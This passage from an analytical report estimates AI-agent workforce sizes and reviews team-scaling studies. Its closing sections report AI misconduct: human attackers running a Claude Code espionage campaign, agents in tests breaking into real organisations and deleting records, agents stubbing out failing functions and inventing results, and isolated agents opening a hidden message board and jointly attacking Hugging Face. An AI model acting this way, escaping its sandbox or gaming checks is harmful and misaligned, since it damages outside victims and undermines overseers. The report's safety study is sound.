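| Leading company's average, 2025 | 1 million | About 0.9 million |
| Leading company's total, end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.74 million |
| Leading company's power, end of 2025 | 2 gigawatts | 1.9 gigawatts |
| Leading company's average, 2026 | 4 million | 2.5 to 3.8 million |
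| Leading company's computing costs, 2026 | $30 billion to $40 billion | About $50 billion |

Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI are for particular dates, so calculating the two yearly averages requires an assumption about growth. If OpenAI's computing power quadrupled smoothly during 2025 and ended the year at 1.74 million, it averaged about 0.94 million. The range for 2026 assumes growth between a doubling and another quadrupling over the year. The scenario's 4 million is therefore probably somewhat high, but falling short of it by a quarter or a third would matter less than the threefold uncertainty about how much work its chips can do. The 2.5 million for the end of 2025 comes from the scenario's story and is hard to reconcile with the supplement's average of 1 million for that year.

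The speed of 230 tokens per second also looks reasonable. OpenAI's Ultrafast version of GPT-6 Astra already runs at perhaps 375, although nobody outside the company knows how many copies OpenAI could run simultaneously at that speed.

Steinhardt expected models in 2030 to produce words at five times the rate of human thought, with a range of 0.5 to 20 times. By his measure, GPT-6 Astra already reaches 5.6 times at its standard speed. He also thought a popular chatbot might produce a million person-days of text a day for its users by 2030. At the rate of human thought he assumed, OpenAI's output in October 2025 was already about 26 million person-days a day.

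Two of Aschenbrenner's assumptions can be checked. He expected the price per token of the best models to stay roughly constant as they improved, and Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. He also assumed 30 million A100-equivalents, or about 10 million H100-equivalents, which is more than the 6.1 million that the five leading developers together held at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone would reach 10 million by the end of 2027 if its stock grew 2.4-fold a year, slower than it has grown recently.

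Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reviewed the whole essay and found that by 21 May 2026 most of its predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true, gained support or stayed on track, but governments and companies had not followed most of its political prescriptions. This record makes Aschenbrenner's chip numbers more credible. It adds less credibility to the 100 million estimate, which depends on models that can do a researcher's whole job and on his very low figure for human thought.

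By October 2025, OpenAI's output would have kept about 6 million instances busy, which matches Amodei's "millions of instances" in number only. Each instance worked at best slightly faster than a human programmer, far below the 10 to 100 times human speed he described, and GPT-5 was not smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields.

### Criticism and revisions of AI 2027

Much of the criticism concerned dates and money. Critics objected to the title *AI 2027* because the authors' median dates for a "superhuman coder", the milestone that Agent-3 represents, were later than 2027. One author replied that 2027 was roughly the most likely single year for each of them, and that each gave at least a 20% chance of reaching the milestone by then. *AI 2027* says that progress during 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than it describes.

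Critics also called the leading company's projected revenue of $140 billion in 2027 implausible, since OpenAI did not expect to pass $125 billion until 2029. The reply was that the figure assumes AI systems as capable as those in the scenario. Revenue affects the number of AI instances a company can run because it pays for chips. The scenario's projection of this spending has so far been too low, since OpenAI's commitments for 2026 exceed it.

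A third objection was that the model produced similar dates almost regardless of how long a task current AI systems could complete. One author disputed this in general but agreed that the model gave unreasonable results when the starting task length was very short.

The dates in AI 2027 have changed since publication. According to a July 2025 note in the scenario, updates to the forecast moved the median 1.5 years later, though 2027 remained a serious possibility. A December 2025 note replaces a graph of AI progress that contained a mistake and adds that one author's overall median was 2030 when the scenario came out.

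A later arrival would mean a larger initial workforce. Dean projects that the leading company's computing power will grow 3.4-fold a year, or about sixfold in 18 months. If Agent-3 arrived in September 2028 instead of March 2027, with the same size, speed and share of the company's chips, OpenBrain could start with about 1.25 million copies instead of 200,000. Slower growth in chip supply or a larger model would reduce that number.

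## What extra copies add in theory and in controlled tests

A thousand copies of a model finish a project less than a thousand times faster than one copy, because some steps have to wait for earlier ones, the copies tend to fail on the same problems, and coordinating them uses tokens. Computer scientists worked out the basic limits decades ago, when they began linking processors. Since 2024, researchers have measured how far similar limits apply to language models.

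### Steps that workers cannot share

Amdahl's law gives the largest possible speedup when several workers share a fixed job:

**speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n)**

Here n is the number of workers and p is the share of the work they can divide. If p is 95%, even an unlimited workforce finishes at most 20 times as fast as one worker. If p is 50%, the limit is twice as fast. The law ignores the time spent on coordination, so real teams should gain less speed than it predicts.

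A hypothetical project might have 1,000 days of work that any number of workers can share, 50 days of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before, and 30 days of waiting for outsiders such as suppliers. Adding workers would shorten only the shared work. Making the workers faster would shorten the reasoning too, but neither change would shorten the wait.

| Workforce | Divisible work (days) | Dependent reasoning (days) | Outside waiting (days) | Total (days) |
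|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 copy at human speed | 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 1,080 |
| 1,000 copies at human speed | 1 | 50 | 30 | 81 |
| 1 million copies at human speed | 0.001 | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| 1 copy at 20 times human speed | 50 | 2.5 | 30 | 82.5 |
| 10 copies at 20 times human speed | 5 | 2.5 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 copies at 20 times human speed | 0.05 | 2.5 | 30 | 33 |

The first thousand copies save 999 days, and the next 999,000 save about one more. A single fast copy does almost as well as 1,000 slow ones. In Dean's calculation for AI 2027, the chips that run 440 slow copies can instead run one copy 30 times as fast. If the slow copies work at human speed, the chips for 1,000 of them could run two fast copies, which would finish this project in 48 days. The slow copies would finish sooner than the fast ones if more of the work were divisible. With 100,000 days of divisible work instead of 1,000,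 the 1,000 slow copies would need 180 days and the two fast ones about 1,700.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the workforce has only one job. Suppose the 1,000 copies at human speed have a long list of such projects and switch to another project whenever one has to wait. Each project takes 1,050 days of actual work, so the copies could complete about 350 a year. No single project would finish in under 80 days, but total output would rise almost in proportion to the number of copies.

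Economists who model research often describe diminishing returns with a power law instead:

**output ∝ (number of workers)^λ, with λ below 1**

If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers produce ten times as much. Returns diminish because researchers duplicate each other's work and try the most promising ideas first. Unlike Amdahl's law, this formula sets no upper limit on output, but each further gain takes more additional researchers than the last. The forecasts in the previous sections imply very different values of λ. Epoch AI's model of training and inference compute uses a λ of 1. Aschenbrenner's assumption that a million times more research effort speeds up progress tenfold corresponds to a λ of about 0.17. Controlled tests rarely use more than ten copies, so they can't show which value fits a workforce of thousands.

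### When labour is not what a project lacks

In some projects, extra copies could be worth nothing. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, written in early 2025, argues that AI developers are short of chips for experiments, not of researchers. It quotes Sholto Douglas, then at Google DeepMind, who guessed that the company's Gemini programme would go about five times faster with ten times as much computing power. AI researchers also need chips to run, and if a developer takes those chips from experiments, the copies have to make up for the lost experiments. The article concludes that "it makes sense to run zero copies" when the AI's ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers.

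Douglas's guess also provides a way to test that conclusion. If ten times the computing makes research five times faster, research speed rises roughly as computing to the power of 0.7. A developer that moved a tenth of its experiment chips to running AI researchers would slow its research by about 7%. The copies would make up for that loss if they made the remaining experiments 8% more productive, for example by catching faulty code before a run or stopping hopeless runs early. They could do this without having better ideas than the best human researchers.

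Those chips could also run many copies. Inference Magazine's very rough guess is that developers spend about 10% of their computing on experiments. For OpenAI in October 2025, a tenth of that share was about 11,000 H100-equivalents. At the earlier rate of 5 to 50 workers per H100-equivalent, copies running on them could do the work of 55,000 to 550,000 people on the software tasks GPT-5 could handle. If research took a hundred times as much computing per task, the figure would still be 550 to 5,500 people. The case for zero copies holds only if this labour could not improve the experiments by 8%.

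Inference Magazine lists reasons its view might be wrong. AI systems might build better tests of new models, which researchers badly need, and they might free people to think harder about what to try next. Writing code faster probably wouldn't help much, according to the article, because Douglas describes the job as mostly working out why an idea failed.

The disagreement is about how far analysis can replace experiments. A haulage firm with ten lorries gains nothing from a thousandth driver, but a laboratory with ten machines might gain a good deal from a thousandth analyst if analysis lets it skip most of its experiments. The benefit is still limited, because some questions can only be answered by experiment.

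### Repeated tries at the same problem

Copies can also attempt the same problem separately. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

**1 − (1 − p)^k**

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 100 attempts and 95% in 300. An attacker with enough chips could make a rare success nearly certain, provided that failed attempts have no consequence beyond the tokens they use.

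Copies of one model are not independent, because they have the same gaps in knowledge. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a set, 50 copies will solve 99.5% of them. But a model can also average 10% by always solving the same tenth of the problems and never the rest, and then 50 copies will still solve only 10%.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early test, gave models up to 10,000 separate attempts at each mathematics or programming problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for $10.80, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for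 $51.

These gains are large, but much smaller than the formula predicts if all the problems are equally hard. If each attempt had a 15.9% chance of fixing any given bug, five attempts would have fixed 58% of the bugs and 250 would have fixed practically all of them. Google's small Gemma-2B model solved 0.02% of a set of competition problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, while the formula predicts 86% for 10,000 attempts. Some very small models in the Pythia family solved none of the competition problems in 10,000 attempts.

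The results of Brown and colleagues also depend on knowing which attempt succeeded. Tests can quickly check software, and proof checkers can do the same for formal mathematics, but word problems have no similar check. When Llama 3 8B tried a set of word problems, the share with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick out the correct answers by majority vote and by having a second model score the attempts. Over the same range, the method that improved more raised the share of problems answered correctly only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

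A reliable check also helps a single copy. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, let models submit answers repeatedly within one run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, resubmitting raised the share solved by 25 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they did not. Even the 9-point gain overstates what the models could do without feedback, because it counts a question as solved if any submission was correct, whether or not the model could tell.

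### Copies that agree too easily

Statisticians have a standard way to discount opinions that overlap. If every pair in a group of N has the same correlation ρ, the group carries as much information as this number of independent members:

**effective size = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)**

With a correlation of 0.1, ten copies count as about five independent ones, a thousand count as 9.9, and a million count as fewer than ten.

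*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applied this idea to teams of up to 30 copies. Each copy answered a question alone, then revised its answer twice after reading the others' answers. A large team's answers were as varied as those of about 1.2 independent members on two sets of multiple-choice questions, and 1.8 on arithmetic problems. When 30 copies revised their arithmetic answers without seeing each other's, their answers were as varied as those of about six independent members.

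Debate between copies did improve accuracy, but mostly because it gave each copy a second look at the question. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran a placebo in which copies read answers to unrelated questions before revising their own. On arithmetic, these copies improved about as much as the copies that debated.

Of the changes they tested, only mixing different models in one team removed the ceiling. Mixing can lower scores if one of the models is weaker. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, combined models of different ability on a web-research task. Teams with a central coordinator scored on average 12.6 points below teams made up only of the strong model, while teams without a coordinator gained 2 points.

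Most of Bertalanič and Fortuna's models were small, with 7 to 32 billion weights. Their measure also concerns copies that answer the same question. Copies that each read a different file can be useful without disagreeing.

### Teams that divide one task

The same study by Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, is the widest comparison of teams with single agents. They tested nine models on six kinds of task. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team: agents that never communicated, agents that discussed the task as equals, agents under a coordinator, and agents that had a coordinator and also communicated with each other. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent. The table shows the change in success rate relative to the single agent.

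| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Routine office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over all tasks and teams, the change was −0.3%. The extremes fit Amdahl's law. To analyse a company, one agent can read regulatory filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. Crafting an object in Minecraft requires looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the object, in that order. Teams assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although any agent could have looked up both immediately, and then used up their budget on messages.

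Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule predicted the outcome in 15 of 16 cases on the software-repair and command-line tasks. The office tasks were an exception, because a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time and the best team still did slightly better. The statistical support is weaker than the paper suggests. The term for this effect in their statistical model was no longer significant once they accounted for having only six kinds of task. A single agent's score remained a significant predictor, but that may only mean that easy tasks are easy for teams too.

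Kim and colleagues also report that agents who don't communicate amplify errors 17.2-fold. They estimated this figure from records of how the agents worked, and it describes extra work caused by coordination failures. Teams failed at tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

The equal budgets make the comparison fair but less informative about an actor with plenty of chips. The average budget was 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt, which four agents had to share. An actor that adds copies by adding chips doesn't have to cut each copy's budget.

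In 2025, Anthropic tested its own research system, in which a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 sends several agents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 to search for parts of the answer, each with its own context. According to ZenML's *Building Production Multi Agent Research Systems with Claude*, which summarises the company's account, the system scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on an internal test. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. According to another summary, *Parallel Subagents Unlock Research Scale*, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, so the system used nearly four times as many as a single agent.

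Much of the improvement may have come from those extra tokens rather than from teamwork. Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance on a web-research test. On a similar test with equal budgets, Kim and colleagues found that the best kind of team gained only 9%. The comparison is rough because the two results come from different models and questions. The cause hardly matters to an attacker with idle chips, because a team is a convenient way to use more tokens than fit into one context. An attacker who pays by the token has to consider whether one agent or a better model would achieve more for the same money. In Anthropic's tests, switching from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than giving Sonnet 3.7 twice as many tokens did.

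### Testing Amdahl's law directly

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, measured how long teams took rather than whether they succeeded. They gave 20 small programming jobs to teams of one to five copies and varied how many of the jobs depended on earlier ones. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2.

When the researchers assigned the jobs in advance, speedups rose with the share of the work that was divisible, as Amdahl's law predicts. Teams gained most when 90% of the work was divisible and almost nothing when only 20% was. At 90%, the law limits five copies to a speedup of 3.6. GPT-5.2 and Gemini fell well short of the limit on the highly divisible work, while Claude's results were not significantly below it. Across all conditions, the median speedup was 1.36.

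When the copies had to agree among themselves who would do what, the median speedup was 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one copy working alone. Copies edited the same file at the same time, replaced each other's finished work and started jobs before the necessary parts existed. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. However, self-organised teams spent about half as long waiting for their slowest member, because fast copies could take over jobs that a slow one had not reached.

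Extra copies also used many more tokens for little or no gain in speed on tasks whose steps depended on one another. When jobs were assigned in advance, teams on the least divisible tasks used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as a single copy and finished 1.13 times as fast. In self-organised teams, token use rose with team size, but speed did not.

Mieczkowski and colleagues explain why a coordinator matters more as a team grows. If all members may message each other, the number of possible channels grows with the square of the team's size. Five copies have ten possible channels, and 1,000 copies have about 500,000. With one coordinator, 1,000 workers need only 1,000 channels, but the coordinator's serial speed limits how fast it can read their reports. A hierarchy of coordinators would spread that load, as it does in human organisations, but each level would lose detail.

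### Larger teams

Most controlled tests use teams far smaller than the workforces in earlier sections. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents on web research. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and most teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped improving at a smaller size. Total turns grew roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7. On that trend, ten agents would take 157 turns for a task that one agent finishes in seven.

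Three studies from 2026 found similar limits in other settings:

- *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance first rises and then falls as a team grows, while token costs grow with the square of its size. On logic problems, extra agents did harm from early on. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B fell by about 27% between one agent and eight.
- *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) gave teams of one to seven agents a memory that lasted from task to task. Larger teams generally did better, but from about the fifth task a team of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents overtook a team of seven.
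- *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) had teams build applications and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight.

In the last result, eight agents was the most efficient team size per agent, but not necessarily the fastest or the one that built the best application. Total token use rose with every agent added, but an operator who cared only about the deadline might still reasonably choose a larger team.

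Bertalanič and Fortuna cite a much larger experiment by Qian and colleagues, who reported that returns levelled off past 1,000 agents. None of these studies tested tens of thousands of agents. The peaks at five to eight agents come from teams that worked on one small task and shared what they found, so they don't apply to a workforce split into thousands of groups of eight, each with its own task. Such a workforce would need enough separate tasks and somebody to collect the results.

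### Longer attempts by newer models

An actor can also give one copy more compute so that it works on a problem for longer. This used to achieve little, because models lost track of what they were doing or repeated the same mistake. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets. AISI worked with Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, and each ran its own private set of hacking exercises.

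On AISI's exercises, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to establish the trend but too small to give precise success rates.

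AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the gain as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on these exercises, the horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. One exercise, a simulated attack on a whole network, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. On that evidence, 30 separate copies with a million tokens each would all have failed, even though their combined budget was 30 million.

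The headcounts in earlier sections assumed that eight one-hour jobs take as many tokens as one day-long job, but the day-long job may take more. Here, 20 times the tokens made the manageable task only about seven times as long. AISI's rough figures show a similar pattern, with thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. If that pattern holds, the same number of tokens supports a considerably smaller workforce on projects that last for weeks than on hour-long tasks.

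The benefit of long runs varies by subject. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Raising it from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, models stopped improving within the 16,000 tokens that evaluators usually allow. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

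The same study compares using a fixed budget for one long attempt with splitting it across ten attempts, each a tenth as long. The ten attempts count as solving a task if any one of them succeeds.

| Test | Total tokens | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 66% | 72% |
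| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 63% | 65% |

Ten attempts beat one in every row of the table, but the table shows only the largest budgets tested. On the three tests where models use tools over many steps (the bottom three rows), ten attempts overtook one only near the largest budget, at 5 million to 10 million tokens or more. Below that, each of the ten had too few tokens to get far. The large gains on medical and academic questions also depend on someone recognising the right answer among ten, which is hard without an expert.

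On all five tests, newer models gained less from the ten attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt, though that result rests on only 12 problems. Probability explains part of the trend toward smaller gains. Ten independent attempts raise a 10% chance of success to 65%, a gain of 55 points, but they can add at most 20 points to an 80% chance. McFadyen and colleagues also found that, on every test except HealthBench, newer models more consistently solved the tasks they were able to solve, which leaves fewer failures for a second copy to correct.

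Older models can still be useful as a second opinion. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. An actor with spare chips might therefore gain more by giving a failed task to a different model than to another copy of the same one.

The newest model in these tests dates from April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 and the GPT-6.2 models are considerably stronger. If the trend has continued, an extra copy of a current model adds less than before when it retries a problem another copy has attempted, but more when it works on a separate long problem, because each copy can now get further without help.

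## Agent teams and AI-run attacks observed in practice

The controlled tests mostly used fewer than ten copies, on tasks researchers had chosen. In 2026, developers published accounts of much larger teams that spent a week or more on a single piece of software. Agents have also broken into real organisations, either under human direction or without anyone intending it.

### Three software projects

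In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how hundreds of agents built a web browser at Cursor. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) used about 64 instances of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Carlini and Sumner work at Anthropic and Lin works at Cursor, and both companies sell AI coding agents.

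| Project | Instances at once | Duration | Cost | Human role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | Just under $20,000 | One researcher designed and adjusted the tests | 100,000 lines; compiles Linux, with some outside help |
| Web browser | Several hundred | About a week | Not published | None during the main run, after many redesigns | Over 1 million lines; buggy and incomplete |
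| Bun in Rust | About 64 | 11 days | About $165,000 | One engineer monitored the agents and changed their instructions | About 1 million lines; passed every test, with 19 known regressions |

Carlini's agents had no coordinator. Each claimed a task by writing a small text file, and if two claimed the same one, the version-control software made the second choose another. This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because that was a single large task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

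Carlini got around this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel and giving the new compiler only a random selection of files. Each agent could then look for bugs in a different part. The sixteen agents became useful again because a person had found a way to divide the work. His method required a finished compiler to compare against, and a team building something with no existing equivalent would have no such reference.

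Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini tried hard to fix the remaining faults but only partly succeeded. He concluded that the program had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. More copies would probably not have helped much, but a better model had already made a large difference. The previous version, Opus 4.5, could produce a working compiler but not one that compiled any large project. According to Willison, Chris Lattner, who has built several compilers, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

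The 16 agents wrote 140 million tokens in two weeks. If all of them ran the whole time, each averaged about 7 tokens per second. Leading models write 30 to 60 tokens per second, so the agents must have spent most of their time reading, running tests or waiting. Multiplying the number of agents by their writing speed would therefore overstate what such a team produces.

### How Cursor and Bun organised more agents

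Cursor's agents also began as equals, using a shared file to claim tasks. They held their claims too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Lin then let them claim tasks without locking the file, which removed some of the waiting, but the agents still avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. Mieczkowski and colleagues found similar problems in controlled tests of self-organised teams of five.

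In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes the design that finally worked. A planner divides the project into tasks and can hand whole areas to sub-planners. Each worker does one task in its own copy of the code, without talking to other workers, and reports to the planner that assigned the task. Lin had earlier added an agent to check and combine the workers' changes, but removed it because hundreds of workers were waiting for its approval.

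Lin also stopped requiring every change to be error-free. Under that rule, a single typo could halt the project while many agents tried to fix it at once. Lin found that without the rule, the number of errors stayed small and steady, though somebody would have to clean up the code before release. Tolerating some errors works for an experimental browser but would work much less well for a job in which one error ruins the result.

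The size of Cursor's team is uncertain. Lin writes that most runs peaked at several hundred agents and that the system reached about 1,000 commits, or saved changes, per hour. In an interview with Willison, Lin said the peak was about 2,000 agents and thousands of commits per hour. Lin also reports that token output grew in proportion to the number of agents, but token output doesn't measure how much working software they produced. The project began with the question of whether ten times the computing would produce ten times as much useful work, and Lin doesn't report a comparison that would answer it. Fortune (2026) noted that running hundreds of agents for days or weeks is still expensive.

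Sumner assigned more of the workforce to checking. The 64 instances worked in 16 groups of four. In each group, one instance wrote a change, two looked for reasons it was wrong, and the fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, so that the writer's assumptions would not influence them.

The first attempt to run the whole translation went wrong within about two minutes, when instances sharing a folder began to hide and discard each other's unfinished work. Sumner banned the commands responsible. Later, when told to make the code compile, some instances replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. The machine also ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Sumner handled such problems mainly by changing the instructions and rerunning the agents rather than repairing the code by hand.

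The job was unusually easy to divide. The agents had to translate 535,000 lines of existing code in 1,448 separate files, and they had a set of tests with about a million checks. Once they had drafted the code, the compiler found about 16,000 errors, which gave them a ready-made list of tasks. According to Sumner, the 19 known regressions (things that worked before the translation but broke after it) have all been fixed, and Anthropic has used the new version in its own coding product since June.

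### What the Bun project implies about headcounts

Bun is one of the few finished projects that can be used to check the earlier conversions from tokens to workers. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, or roughly 750 working days between them.

| Quantity | Bun project | Earlier estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written per human working day | 0.9 million | 0.8 million to 8 million |
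| Human-equivalent workers per instance | About 1 | 0.4 to 4 |
| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | 113,000 | 128,000 for a long coding session |
| Cost per hour of human work | About $27 | $1 to $10 for GPT-5 |

The first two rows support the conversion based on METR's software tasks, although that conversion came from jobs lasting about an hour. Both rows depend on Sumner's guess about how long people would have taken. If the engineers had needed only six months, each instance would have done the work of half a person.

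Judging by the third row, large software projects resemble Epoch AI's long coding sessions much more than its typical requests. About 92% of the tokens read came from stored records of earlier text, which are cheaper to process than new text. Even so, reading helps explain why an hour of work cost several times more than the GPT-5 estimate, which counted only the tokens written. Fable was also a more expensive model, and three of every four instances were reviewing or correcting other instances' work.

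Building the browser took far more tokens than Bun. Lin reports "trillions". If the total was 2 trillion, the agents processed about 2 million tokens per line of code, compared with about 78,000 for Bun. Lin's total may include failed designs, but much of the difference is probably because translating a tested program is easier than designing a new one.

### From faster coding to finished software

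Showcase projects don't measure how much AI adds to everyday software work, where people also have to decide what to build, review the changes and test the result. Suppose coding takes a third of the time a company spends on a release, and agents make it three times as fast while the rest takes as long as before. By Amdahl's law, the company could then release about 29% more software in the same time. Even if coding took no time, the increase would be only 50%.

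Agents can raise that limit by taking over some of the work other than coding. In the Bun project, agents also reviewed the changes, and the tests already existed, so reviewing and writing tests held up coding less.

Emberson found that coding-agent use at OpenAI was doubling every month. This shows that researchers find the agents worth running, but use alone doesn't show how much faster their research goes.

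### A campaign that people directed

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. People chose the targets and set up a system in which instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked in groups. Only a small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

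Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. People mainly started each operation and approved the important steps. If the AI's share of the work would otherwise have taken up 80% to 90% of staff time, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations.

Claude's errors reduced that advantage because the attackers had to check its claims. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results. For example, it reported login details that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. If checking added 10% of the original workload to the human share, the gain would fall to between 3.3 and 5 times.

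The campaign involved thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second, then corrected the figure, which greatly lowers estimates of the attackers' workforce. If these were requests to the model and each took about eight seconds, as in the earlier example of an agent's step, three per second would keep about 24 instances busy, while three thousand per second would have required about 24,000.

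Many instances acted together in this case, but Anthropic didn't publish their number or the cost. It also released no technical data that other investigators could use to trace the attackers, so the 80% to 90% figure rests on the company's own analysis.

### Single runs that reached real systems

In 2026, models also broke into real organisations during tests that were meant to be simulations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four such incidents. In each test, Claude had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional target's computer. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

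| Model | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |
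| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task |

In every run, a single instance worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. One instance with enough time was therefore able to cause real harm, at least against these targets and without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models.

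The four Opus 4.7 runs attacked the same company without contacting each other. All four wrongly assumed that a real company was part of the exercise because they could reach it and its name matched. Separate copies with a shared weakness could look much like a coordinated team to the victim.

Anthropic's search for these cases was unusually broad. It first reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents in July. That review had missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, and the fourth incident was among them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. Seven runs out of 481 million is not a useful estimate of how often such behaviour occurs, because few of those runs would have given a model both a hacking task and an open internet connection.

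In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that the internet it could see was simulated. By September it had concluded instead that the models were reckless and tended to misread evidence in favour of continuing. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

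Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident, separate from the four, in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions online.

### Hundreds of agents against Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, did involve a large team. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found that they could leave messages for each other through a shared system for downloading software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reconstructs what followed:

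- **8 July:** One agent started the main message board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.
- **10 July:** An agent found working Hugging Face login details on the internet and shared them.
- **11 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others dropped what they were doing to join in.
- **12 July:** They had reached private databases and code. Many of the agents then stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish.
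- **13 July:** Hugging Face shut out the rest.

About 1,200 agents used the board over this period, and about 700 took part in the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. No person directed them. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, after heavy agent activity caused an outage, and restarted its experiments the next day.

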